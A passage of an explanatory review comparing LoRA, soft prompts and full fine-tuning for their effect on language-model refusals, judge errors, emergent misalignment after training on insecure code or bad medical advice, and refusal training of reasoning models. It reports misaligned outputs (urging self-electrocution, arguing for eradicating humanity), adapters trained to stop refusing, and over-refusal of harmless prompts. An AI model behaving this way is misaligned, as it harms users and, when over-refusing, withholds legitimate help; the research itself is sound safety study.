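Across the 235 fine-tuned models in the analysis, safety fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But LoRA and IA3 tended to preserve or improve safety, while prompt tuning and P-tuning tended to reduce it. P-tuning reduced safety in all 11 categories and prompt tuning in seven, while LoRA and IA3 each improved it in six.

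The effect also depended on the starting model. Llama changed little with any method, while Gemma became less safe in every category and was the only model with a significant average decline. Mistral varied most, often becoming safer with adapters but much less safe with soft prompts. Some of the largest average declines were in categories where the original models had been safest.

Results were worse when Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on programming exercises. Overall safety fell significantly, though adapters again usually reduced it less than soft prompts did.

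The averages may understate the worst outcomes because the researchers excluded 10 models that failed to produce valid output and 19 whose conversational ability had collapsed. Thirteen of those 19 were Llama models trained with prompt tuning.

### Fewer trained weights did not mean more safety

Soft prompts train the fewest weights but did not preserve safety best, which suggests that safety does not depend mainly on how few weights a method trains. A 20-token prompt for Llama-3-8B has about 82,000 trained weights (20 vectors of 4,096 numbers each), while a rank-4 LoRA adapter has about 1.7 million even if it covers only two attention matrices in each layer.

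The table shows these counts for Llama and the average change in safety across all four models, in percentage points. The safety results come from a follow-up experiment by Taraghi and colleagues, which trained the models for five epochs with different update sizes for each method. The counts follow from Llama's dimensions, and the LoRA counts assume the two-matrix arrangement.

| Method | Setting | Trained weights | Change in safety |
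|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 20 tokens | 0.08 million | −6.3 |
| Prompt tuning | 50 tokens | 0.20 million | −8.2 |
| Prompt tuning | 100 tokens | 0.41 million | −13.2 |
| IA3 | Three vectors per layer | 0.62 million | +1.0 |
| LoRA | Rank 4 | 1.7 million | +4.9 |
| LoRA | Rank 8 | 3.4 million | +6.1 |
| LoRA | Rank 16 | 6.8 million | +7.1 |

The methods that trained the most weights had the best safety scores, but within prompt tuning, longer prompts did worse. P-tuning followed neither pattern. Its safety score fell by 15.3 points with 20 tokens but rose by 2.3 with 50 and 2.6 with 100. The differences between settings of the same method were not statistically significant, so they don't show that a higher rank improves safety. But the table doesn't support the idea that training fewer weights protects refusals either.

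How well a fine-tuning method preserves safety behaviour may depend more on where it intervenes than on how many weights it trains. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that soft prompts may bypass safeguards because they change the input directly, while adapters leave more of the original safety behaviour intact.

Because an improvement in safety is also a change in behaviour, a method that preserved the original model perfectly would have scored zero, and IA3 came closest to that. LoRA's gains suggest that the models learned something from the data, which were responses that GPT-4 had rated highly for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Mistral had the most room to improve and may account for much of the average gain.

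These results do not show whether LoRA protects refusals better than full fine-tuning, because Taraghi and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning. They also used the same learning rates for every method and did not compare models that had learned the same amount.

### Full fine-tuning with better settings

Kim and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and also searched for settings that would make full fine-tuning safer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, varying the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each update. Lower learning rates and larger batches generally preserved more refusals. When these settings slowed learning, they trained for more epochs to rule out less training as the reason more refusals survived.

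The table gives results in percent. The first two columns show how often the models responded unsafely to plain harmful requests and to jailbreak prompts, which disguise such requests to get around refusals. The last column shows performance on similarly complex harmless prompts, where higher is better.

| Method | Harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, default settings | 16.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
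| Full fine-tuning, best settings | 4.6 | 48.9 | 74.8 |
| LoRA | 3.7 | 44.4 | 73.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, weight averaging | 2.5 | 37.3 | 80.0 |

Compared with full fine-tuning at the default settings, LoRA cuts unsafe responses from 16.0% to 3.7%. Compared with full fine-tuning at the best settings, its advantage shrinks to less than one percentage point on plain harmful requests and about four and a half points on jailbreak prompts. Most of LoRA's apparent benefit on plain requests could therefore be achieved by choosing better settings, without restricting the weights.

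Better settings did not much reduce how well the model learned in this case. On an instruction-following test graded from 1 to 10, full fine-tuning scored 4.5 with default settings and 4.9 with the best ones. On Alpaca, the best settings cut unsafe responses from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the instruction-following score fell slightly, from 5.0 to 4.7. The comparison with LoRA is less certain because it leaves out LoRA's instruction-following score.

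Both LoRA and the best settings also made the model somewhat worse on harmless prompts. Some of the safety improvement may therefore come from the model refusing more often in general rather than better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Better settings did not solve the problem for every model. They reduced the rate of unsafe responses to plain harmful requests from 63% to 13% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49% to 18% in Phi-3.

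Weight averaging had the best safety results in the table. It keeps a running average of the weights during full fine-tuning:

average after step t = η × (previous average) + (1 − η) × (current weights)

Kim and colleagues say this averaging retains safety knowledge from the original model. With η at 0.25, the setting they found best, the formula on its own would reduce the original weights' share of the average to less than a millionth after ten steps, so the benefit more likely comes from smoother or smaller updates than from a lasting link to those weights. Raising η to 0.4 eliminated unsafe responses but lowered the instruction-following score to 3.3.

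The researchers say LoRA helps because it limits the size of the update. But a low rank alone doesn't limit the size, so if the update was small in this experiment, the training settings may have been responsible.

These results seem to conflict with those of Taraghi and colleagues, who found that the learning rate had no consistent effect on safety. But they tested only two rates, with restricted methods and different data, and excluded some of the models that high rates had broken. The best batch size also seems to depend on the task, since Joshi and colleagues preserved more of a model's earlier abilities with smaller batches.

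LoRA can also be less safe than full fine-tuning. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on five subsets of harmless data, the fully fine-tuned models responded harmfully to at most 10.7% of test requests. With LoRA, the rate for the worst subset was between 41% and 71%, depending on the dataset and how the researchers had ranked the examples. They used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA and did not report how much each model had learned, so this is no fairer a test of rank than a comparison that favours LoRA. Still, the results show that freezing the original weights is not enough to preserve refusals.

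### When a judge mistakes a broken answer for a harmful one

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if the safety test measures something other than safety. To study this problem, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council used LoRA to train two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). They tested the models after each of five epochs with 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks.

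Harmfulness generally rose in the first or second epoch and then fell. By the end, both eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B was safer on average. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was more harmful on average. The researchers don't know why safety recovered.

The next table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful. Each dataset's results come from the LoRA checkpoint that learned the task best.

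| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| True-or-false questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

ARC answers consist of a single letter, and after training on ARC, the two Qwen models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. In one Qwen3-4B checkpoint that the researchers examined, Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Both models appear to have become dangerous after this training, but in that checkpoint many of the unsafe labels reflect a lost ability to respond sensibly.

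Such errors can make two methods appear to differ in safety. Suppose full fine-tuning makes a model reply "C" to everything, while a LoRA model still writes sentences and refuses harmful requests. The judge's scores might suggest that LoRA preserved safety and full fine-tuning destroyed it, although neither model would help anyone do harm. In this example, LoRA preserved the ability to write a proper response.

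If the judge counted every meaningless reply as safe, the broken model would score as well as the one that refused. Simple keyword tests, which Kim and colleagues used for their main results, make the opposite error by counting any reply without a recognized refusal phrase as unsafe. Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4o to grade how harmful the responses were, and its grades confirmed that better settings for full fine-tuning helped.

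Because harmfulness rises and then falls during fine-tuning, comparisons between methods can also be misleading. If one method learns faster and both are tested after one epoch, the slower one may be near its most harmful point while the faster one has already recovered. Testing at several checkpoints, and comparing the methods at points where they have learned equal amounts, would reduce this risk.

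Judges and benchmarks also measure safety differently. A model can respond to a harmful request without refusing or helping, for example by explaining the danger. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second judge to measure how often the models complied with requests, and its compliance rates were higher than Llama Guard's harmfulness rates. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

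This may help explain why studies of similar training reach different conclusions. *RefusalGuard (2026)* reports that LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, made Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe, though training on harmful data reduced safety more. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems and found that harmful responses rose by less than two points.

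The poor results for soft prompts are probably not just a judging error. Taraghi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reassess 19,800 responses, with instructions to label a response safe if it gave no practical help with harm, which should cover meaningless replies. GPT-4.1 still labeled 28.5% of responses from prompt-tuned models unsafe, while Llama Guard 2 labeled 28.8% unsafe. For rank-4 LoRA, the figures were 15.8% and 13.8%. The two judges gave many individual responses different labels, but both rated soft prompts less safe than rank-4 LoRA.

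Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of a model's responses alongside their safety, and they used each response's perplexity under a separate language model to measure coherence. Their study had no full fine-tuning runs and averaged its main results over LoRA ranks 16 and 64. It therefore offers better ways to test whether restricting capacity has a protective effect, but doesn't establish that it does.

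### The claim that adapters are a safety sandbox

In *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, Nair and Tao (2026) call parameter-efficient fine-tuning a "safety sandbox" and say that developers in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare must use it to preserve a model's safeguards. However, their experiments measured only mathematical ability.

Nair and Tao trained five small models, with between 135 million and two billion weights, on 10,000 mathematics problems. They base their safety claim on the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on SVAMP, a set of short word problems whose varied wording tests whether a model understands the question. The original model solved 2.33% of these problems. After full fine-tuning it solved none, and after LoRA it solved 1.00%. They interpret the drop to zero as a collapse of the model's robustness training, and infer that full fine-tuning also overwrote its safety training.

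The experiment does not support a conclusion about refusals, because it included no harmful requests and did not count refusals. Even as a test of mathematics, the result is weak, because the original model's SVAMP score was already very low and LoRA cut it by more than half. The original model solved 35.6% of the GSM8K problems, which usually take more steps, so its low SVAMP score may reflect a problem with answer format or scoring. Full fine-tuning raised the GSM8K score to 38.6%, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in mathematical ability.

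Nair and Tao also argue that adapters preserve safety because they sit on top of frozen weights. But the model's behaviour depends on the sum of the frozen weights and the adapter, so an adapter can cancel the effect of the frozen weights. Taraghi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that small adapters are also enough to deliberately train a model to stop refusing.

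## Insecure code and bad medical advice: when low rank spreads misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave on subjects the examples never mention, and in at least one case LoRA spread this misbehaviour more than full fine-tuning did. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. The LoRA models gave about ten times as many misaligned answers as the fully fine-tuned ones, and those with the smallest adapters gave the most. Smaller models did not show this pattern, and a study that included harmful advice found more misbehaviour at higher ranks.

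### Harmful answers to harmless questions

Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. A typical flaw would let an attacker slip commands into a database, and the examples did not mention it. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It appeared in roughly 20% of GPT-4o's answers to the test questions and about 5% of those from an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

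An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to harmless questions, whereas a model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful. One problem can occur without much of the other. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, induced emergent misalignment in a model with 14 billion weights and saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests.

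To measure misalignment, most studies have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues warn that the resulting rates depend on the judge, the thresholds and the questions, of which there are often fewer than ten. Comparing two methods within one study is therefore more reliable than comparing rates from different studies. A model that has become less capable can also look misaligned.

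### The same insecure code with both methods

Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using the same 6,000 insecure examples, prompt format and starting weights for both. They ran the comparison on the pretrained base model and on the chat model Alibaba made from it. The LoRA adapters had rank 32 and covered every large matrix, and training made one pass through the data. As a control, they repeated each run with secure answers to the same programming requests.

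They then sampled at least 800 answers from each model to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used. Their judge, a Qwen3 model, agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of the 678 answers that both graded. The rates below are shares of all answers, including incoherent ones and those written in code, so they are slightly lower than the usual measure would give. The last two columns show how far each rate exceeded that of the model trained on secure code.

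| Starting model | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA, excess over secure code | Full fine-tuning, excess over secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 3.41 | 0.34 | +3.31 | +0.16 |
| Base model | 1.84 | 0.06 | +1.41 | −0.03 |

The excess for LoRA was statistically distinguishable from zero in both models, though the 95% interval for the chat model ran from 0.84 to 6.28 points. The excess for full fine-tuning was not distinguishable from zero. This difference between the two methods held in four repeated runs of each.

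Models trained on code often reply in code even to ordinary questions, which could hide misalignment in the fully fine-tuned models. Drake and Eberstadt tested this with the coding version of Qwen2.5-32B. When they asked a fully fine-tuned model to reason in words first, the share of its answers written in prose rose from 26% to about 90%, but at most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

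### More misbehaviour at lower ranks

Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of four ranks on the insecure code and found that misalignment fell as rank increased. If a small adapter protected the original model's behaviour, misalignment should have risen with rank.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, coherent prose only (%) | Coherent answers (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
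| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 79 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 86 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 92 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 93 | 5.4 |

The rate among prose answers fell too, so the decline isn't only because larger adapters replied in code more often. The rank-1 model also gave more incoherent answers, which suggests the smallest adapter did the most damage in general.

Each row comes from a single training run. Rank 32 scored 5.1% here and 3.41% in the main comparison, so chance could easily change the gap between neighbouring ranks. Chance is less likely to explain the whole fall from 10.4% to 1.3%, or from about 83 misaligned answers to about 10.

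### The misaligned persona

Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small adapter lacks the capacity for a solution specific to insecure code. In their account, the model already represents a misaligned persona, a general pattern of malicious behaviour that it could have learned from its training text. Strengthening this persona makes insecure code somewhat more likely, so it is the easiest way for a small adapter to reduce the training loss, but it also affects the model's answers on every other subject. A larger adapter, or full fine-tuning, can learn to write insecure code without strengthening the persona.

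To look for the persona inside the model, they compared its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on misaligned and aligned answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction P. They also measured the drift Δ, which is how far fine-tuning shifted the model's average activations on a fixed set of prompts, and calculated

cos(Δ, P)

The value is positive if fine-tuning moved the model toward the persona and negative if it moved the model away. It was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 with full fine-tuning.

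Several experiments suggest that this direction affects behaviour. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, one model gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. Removing the direction cut this to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference. Adding the direction to a model that shared only pretraining with the model it came from raised misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with 1.1% for random directions.

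Reframing the training examples also removed the misbehaviour, without any change in rank. Drake and Eberstadt used inoculation prompting, which here meant adding text to the training prompts that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. With rank-32 LoRA, the chat model's share of misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero. This fits the persona account, because a model that writes insecure code on request doesn't need to be malicious. But the model also learned less of the insecure coding itself, and the insecure share of its code fell from about 28% to 10%.

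The evidence that full fine-tuning finds a narrow solution is weaker. At the end of training, the model fully fine-tuned on insecure code had an insecure-code rate of 10.8%, compared with 9.7% for the one trained on secure code, so it had hardly learned to write insecure code. The movement away from the persona also had little to do with insecure code, since the cosine averaged −0.073 over four runs after insecure code and −0.065 after secure code. LoRA's positive values did depend on the data, since its cosine was close to zero after secure code. However, the researchers had estimated P from misaligned LoRA models, so some agreement with LoRA's drift is unsurprising.

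The rank-1 adapter probably wasn't short of storage either. A rank-1 adapter on every large matrix of Qwen2.5-32B has about 8.4 million weights, which could store some 17 million bits by Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb. The 6,000 answers would hold only about 3 million bits, even if they averaged 500 tokens each. If low rank did cause the misbehaviour, it may have done so by making the narrow solution harder to find in training, rather than by leaving too little room for it. Drake and Eberstadt did not test whether the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found in LoRA models carry the persona.

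Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty on distance from the original weights, which did not have the same effect as low rank. Misaligned answers stayed at about 1% or less at every penalty strength they tried. The stronger penalties also stopped the model from learning to write insecure code, so those runs provide little evidence about how a learned habit spreads.

### Smaller models and bad medical advice

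The rise at low rank appeared only in the largest model. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 on the same insecure code, misaligned answers stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. They also trained Gemma-2-27B, a Google model nearly the same size as Qwen2.5-32B. It learned to write about twice as much insecure code as its control, but misaligned answers rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which was not quite statistically significant.

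Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the chat model on 7,049 health questions with harmful answers, and it then gave misaligned answers to 22.1% of the unrelated questions, compared with 1.0% after training on good medical advice. The seven-billion-weight model reached about 24% with bad advice, so a small model can become broadly misaligned even though insecure code barely affects it.

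Bad medical advice is more openly harmful than insecure code, which might explain the difference. To test this, the researchers had the training examples rated separately for harmfulness, and they fully fine-tuned models on two more kinds of bad advice. The last column of the table shows how strongly the training loss still depended on the persona direction after fine-tuning.

| Training data | How openly harmful | Misaligned answers (%) | Dependence on the persona |
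|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7 | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9 | 0.130 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4 | 0.106 |

Sports advice was the most openly harmful but produced less than a third as much misalignment as medical advice, so how harmful the examples look can't fully explain how much misalignment they produce.

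### Distance and capacity

Drake and Eberstadt explain these results by the capacity of the method and how close the training task is to general misbehaviour. In their account, giving bad medical advice is already close to being a harmful assistant, so a model that learns to do it becomes broadly misaligned whatever the method. Writing insecure code is less close, so a model can learn it as a separate habit if the method has enough capacity, and relies on the persona only if the method is restricted.

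The account fits their results, but they have no good independent measure of distance. Their geometric measure barely separated medical advice from code. The persona dependence in the table ranks the four datasets correctly, but they calculated it from the trained models, so a developer can't yet use it to identify dangerous data before training. They also didn't train LoRA on the medical advice, so they left one of the account's predictions untested.

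GPT-4o is a difficult case for the account. Drake and Eberstadt report that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) misaligned it by full fine-tuning on insecure code, a combination that had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-32B. They suggest that insecure code may lie closer to general misbehaviour in GPT-4o. That is possible, but without a way to measure that distance in GPT-4o, the account could fit either result.

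Task type may be a more concrete way to think about distance. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained LoRA adapters on harmful answers in three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread easily across subjects, but more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with a different one. The effects of training on harmful advice in one field would therefore carry over readily to open-ended questions that invite advice, while the effects of training on insecure code would carry over less because writing code is a different task. This could explain why misalignment spreads further from medical advice than from insecure code, though not why it spreads further from medical advice than from advice about sport.

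### Drift from the chat model toward the base model

Another possible explanation for emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning undoes some of the chat model's post-training and returns it to something like the base model. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by measuring how far each fine-tuned model's activations had moved along the line from the chat model's average activations to the base model's.

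All the chat models moved toward the base model, whichever method and data the researchers used. They moved in similar directions, with cosines between 0.75 and 0.80. But on insecure code, full fine-tuning moved the model about twice as far as LoRA did, 123 units compared with 59. The distances for secure code were almost the same, at 117 and 62.

The fully fine-tuned models hardly misbehaved, though they should have misbehaved most if drift toward the base model caused the misbehaviour. Which method preserves more depends on the measure, because LoRA kept the model closer to the original chat model but changed its conduct on unrelated questions more. The eight questions include no harmful requests, so the experiment can't show whether the extra drift under full fine-tuning made the model refuse fewer of them.

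### Learning rates and unequal learning

LoRA usually needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, but Drake and Eberstadt used half the full fine-tuning rate for it (0.00001 compared with 0.00002). The mismatch is smaller than it looks because they used rank-stabilized LoRA, which multiplies the adapter's output by α/√r instead of α/r. With α at 64 and a rank of 32, that factor is about 11.3 instead of 2, so each step changes the model more than it would with standard LoRA at the same learning rate. LoRA may still have trained less intensively than full fine-tuning.

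It is hard to say whether the higher learning rate favoured LoRA. It might have produced a larger update and more misbehaviour, or it might have helped the adapter find a narrow solution. Drake and Eberstadt tried three learning rates and up to three epochs for full fine-tuning, and at most 1.6% of the resulting models' coherent prose was misaligned. These rates included the one they used for LoRA, so the difference in rates in the main comparison doesn't explain why full fine-tuning produced so little misalignment. They report no similar search for LoRA.

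The scaling also complicates the comparison between ranks. Unlike the ordinary scaling, dividing by the square root of the rank makes the first updates larger at higher ranks if α stays the same. Drake and Eberstadt do not give α for these runs, so the higher-rank adapters may have had larger updates as well as more directions to use.

The adapters had also learned different amounts, with an insecure-code rate of 1.4% at rank 1 and 5.4% at rank 64, compared with 10.8% for full fine-tuning. The rank-1 model might have misbehaved because it had too little capacity. Alternatively, misbehaviour might rise early in training and then fade. The order of the ranks could then reflect how far each adapter had progressed, with the rank-1 model still at an early stage that larger adapters pass through quickly.

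Drake and Eberstadt found no such stage in full fine-tuning. Misaligned answers never exceeded 0.75% at any of their eight checkpoints. But full fine-tuning can change a model very quickly, and their first checkpoint came after 11 steps, so they may have missed it. Running the same test on the larger adapters would be more informative, as would training the rank-1 adapter until it wrote as much insecure code as the rank-64 one.

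### The opposite pattern in other models

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that misbehaviour rose with rank in four smaller models. They trained LoRA adapters on datasets that included insecure code and bad medical advice, using 1,000 examples at a time. They attached the adapters to only two of the attention matrices in each layer. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, leaving out refusals, code and incoherent text.

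| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 37 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 10 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| All four | 7 | 23 | 29 |

Medical advice probably accounts for most of this misbehaviour, since Llama's rate was only 4% after fine-tuning on insecure code in the main experiments. Accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell at every rank, by an average of 5.8 points at rank 4, 8.3 at rank 16 and 8.8 at rank 128, with most of the loss in Mistral and Gemma.

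Full fine-tuning also produced frequent misbehaviour. Nghiem and colleagues used it to train the same models on risky financial advice and on subtly wrong professional advice, with three runs for each combination of model and dataset. In each of the 24 runs, the model gave misaligned answers between 17% and 37% of the time. After training on the wrong professional advice, Qwen did so 12% to 18% of the time with LoRA and 28% to 34% with full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the low rank had limited the misbehaviour.

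These results are weaker evidence for restriction than they may appear. A rank-4 adapter may cause less misbehaviour only because it learns less of the bad advice, and Nghiem and colleagues did not match the models on how much they had learned. They also did just one run for each combination of model, dataset and rank.

The distance account partly fits this pattern. It implies that training on harmful advice makes a model misbehave whatever the fine-tuning method, and LoRA at ranks 16 and 128 did spread misbehaviour in these smaller models. But it doesn't explain why two of the four models were almost unaffected at rank 4, unless those adapters had barely learned the task.

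LoRA and full fine-tuning also changed the models' activations in similar ways. Nghiem and colleagues tracked the drift along seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. On the harmful advice, the cosine between the drifts from the two methods was at least 0.91, though full fine-tuning reached its final level of drift within about ten steps and LoRA took about 60. In Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, by contrast, the two methods moved in opposite directions along the persona axis. The similar drifts on harmful advice suggest that this opposition may be specific to that model or that data.

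### What rank-1 adapters can show

In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter while developing small, simple cases ("model organisms") for studying the effect. They also found it under full fine-tuning on harmful advice, in models of up to 14 billion weights. Even the lowest rank is therefore not enough to make narrow harmful training safe, though a higher rank could still be worse.

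Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-1 experiment in July 2026 with Qwen2.5-14B and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. They also trained a rank-32 version with adapters throughout the network. Both versions became misaligned, but they differed in α, learning rate and adapter placement as well as rank, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

The study is more useful as a warning that details of a dataset can easily mislead. Rao and colleagues alternated harmful and safe financial advice, and at first about 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore the model, which then resisted further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when the lengths were similar, the model could become misaligned again. Turner and colleagues had reported a sudden change of direction in the adapter's weights as misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues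 saw one such change, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour and did not recur in later phases.

Soligo and colleagues had already compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in an appendix to a 2026 paper, using openly harmful text and a model with 14 billion weights. As Drake and Eberstadt point out, that comparison did not include code with hidden flaws or the 32-billion-weight model. They found a large difference in favour of full fine-tuning only when they combined the two. Soligo and colleagues' main finding was that models learn general misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour confined to one subject. This supports one part of the persona account, that the general solution can be easier to learn, but it does not show that rank affects which solution a model learns.

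### A preference for familiar features

LoRA may also be more likely than full fine-tuning to build on what a model already represents. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that LoRA favours features that were common in the pretraining data, while full fine-tuning favours simple features whatever the task.

If a misaligned persona is one of those common features, this preference could explain why LoRA strengthened it in Qwen2.5-32B. Drake and Eberstadt found that the persona direction could distinguish misaligned from aligned text fairly well even in the base model, so it existed before post-training. The preference could operate even if the adapter had storage to spare, which avoids one difficulty with their own explanation.

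Neither paper tested this link, and the preference for simple features could count against it. A general rule such as "be harmful" may be simpler than a rule that applies only to certain kinds of code, in which case full fine-tuning should have favoured it too. A test could use both methods to train models on two harmful habits that are equally easy to learn, only one of which resembles something common in the pretraining data, and compare how far each spreads.

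## Adding refusals to reasoning models with a small adapter

Training a model to reason at length before answering often weakens its refusals, so developers may add a round of refusal training afterwards. With full fine-tuning, that round can remove much of the model's reasoning ability. LoRA avoided most of this loss in direct comparisons, and refusal may be simple enough for a very small adapter to learn. But neither of the two main studies reports a learning-rate sweep for full fine-tuning, and neither used a benchmark to measure how often its models refused harmless requests.

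### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from a Qwen chat model with 32 billion weights. Reasoning training had raised its average score on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA) from 40.8% to 63.4%. The same training had also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

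They then fully fine-tuned the model for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In their dataset, DirectRefusal, every response is the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the reasoning score fell to 32.5%, lower than before reasoning training. When they trained on 1,000 examples from SafeChain instead, a dataset of longer, reasoned responses, the model kept a reasoning score of 56.3% but still answered 30.8% of the requests harmfully.

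Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

where J is the reasoning score, θ₀ is the set of weights before safety training and θ is the set after it. For DirectRefusal, the tax here was 30.9 points.

### The same refusals with a rank-1 adapter

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models on DirectRefusal, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The models were two versions of Qwen, with 7 and 14 billion weights, and a version of Llama with 8 billion. All three had already been trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The LoRA adapters had rank 1 and covered only the feed-forward layers.

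They measured safety on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate typical usage policies, and on BeaverTails, which covers 14 kinds of harm. For reasoning, they used AIME, GPQA and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and averaged the accuracy of eight answers to each question. They tested a checkpoint after every epoch.

The paper reports these results only in plots. The original models reasoned well but were unsafe, and full fine-tuning made them safe but worse at reasoning. The LoRA models were about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones and reasoned almost as well as the originals. With LoRA, the 14-billion-weight model scored slightly lower on programming and Llama scored slightly lower on AIME, while the smallest model improved on some tests.

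Full fine-tuning did not get a learning-rate sweep. Both methods used a rate of 0.00005, which is effectively much lower for LoRA, although LoRA also trained for ten epochs instead of five. A lower rate might have reduced the loss from full fine-tuning, as it did when Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics.

### Rank, matrices and layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared adapter settings on the 14-billion-weight model by plotting the best trade-offs across epochs. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA, so higher ranks offered no clear benefit.

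Adding adapters to the attention layers made little difference. Each feed-forward layer has three large matrices, called the gate, up and down projections. Adapting only the up projection worked about as well as adapting all three, and better on programming, while adapting only the down projection was clearly worse.

They then restricted the up-projection adapters to 16 of the model's 48 layers. Adapting layers 17 to 32 gave a better trade-off than adapting layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. It matched adapting all 48 layers on AIME and GPQA and was slightly worse on programming. Based on the model's dimensions, an adapter for 16 layers has about 300,000 trained weights, or 0.002% of the model.

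These tests show where a small adapter works well, but each compares one adapter with another, so they don't show that restriction is necessary.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can score well on safety by refusing too much. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure excessive refusal, but how they ran their programming tests suggests that it affected the results. The standard test software starts each answer with a sentence introducing a program. They removed that sentence because it led the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused. Some of the safety tax on programming may therefore come from refusals rather than lost skill.

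Two later studies trained models on DirectRefusal and measured over-refusal with XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones (for example, asking how to kill a Python process). *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used full fine-tuning on s1.1-7B. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used rank-32 LoRA on two of the models that Xue and Mirzasoleiman had trained. The table shows percentages before and after training.

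| Model | Method | Reasoning | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
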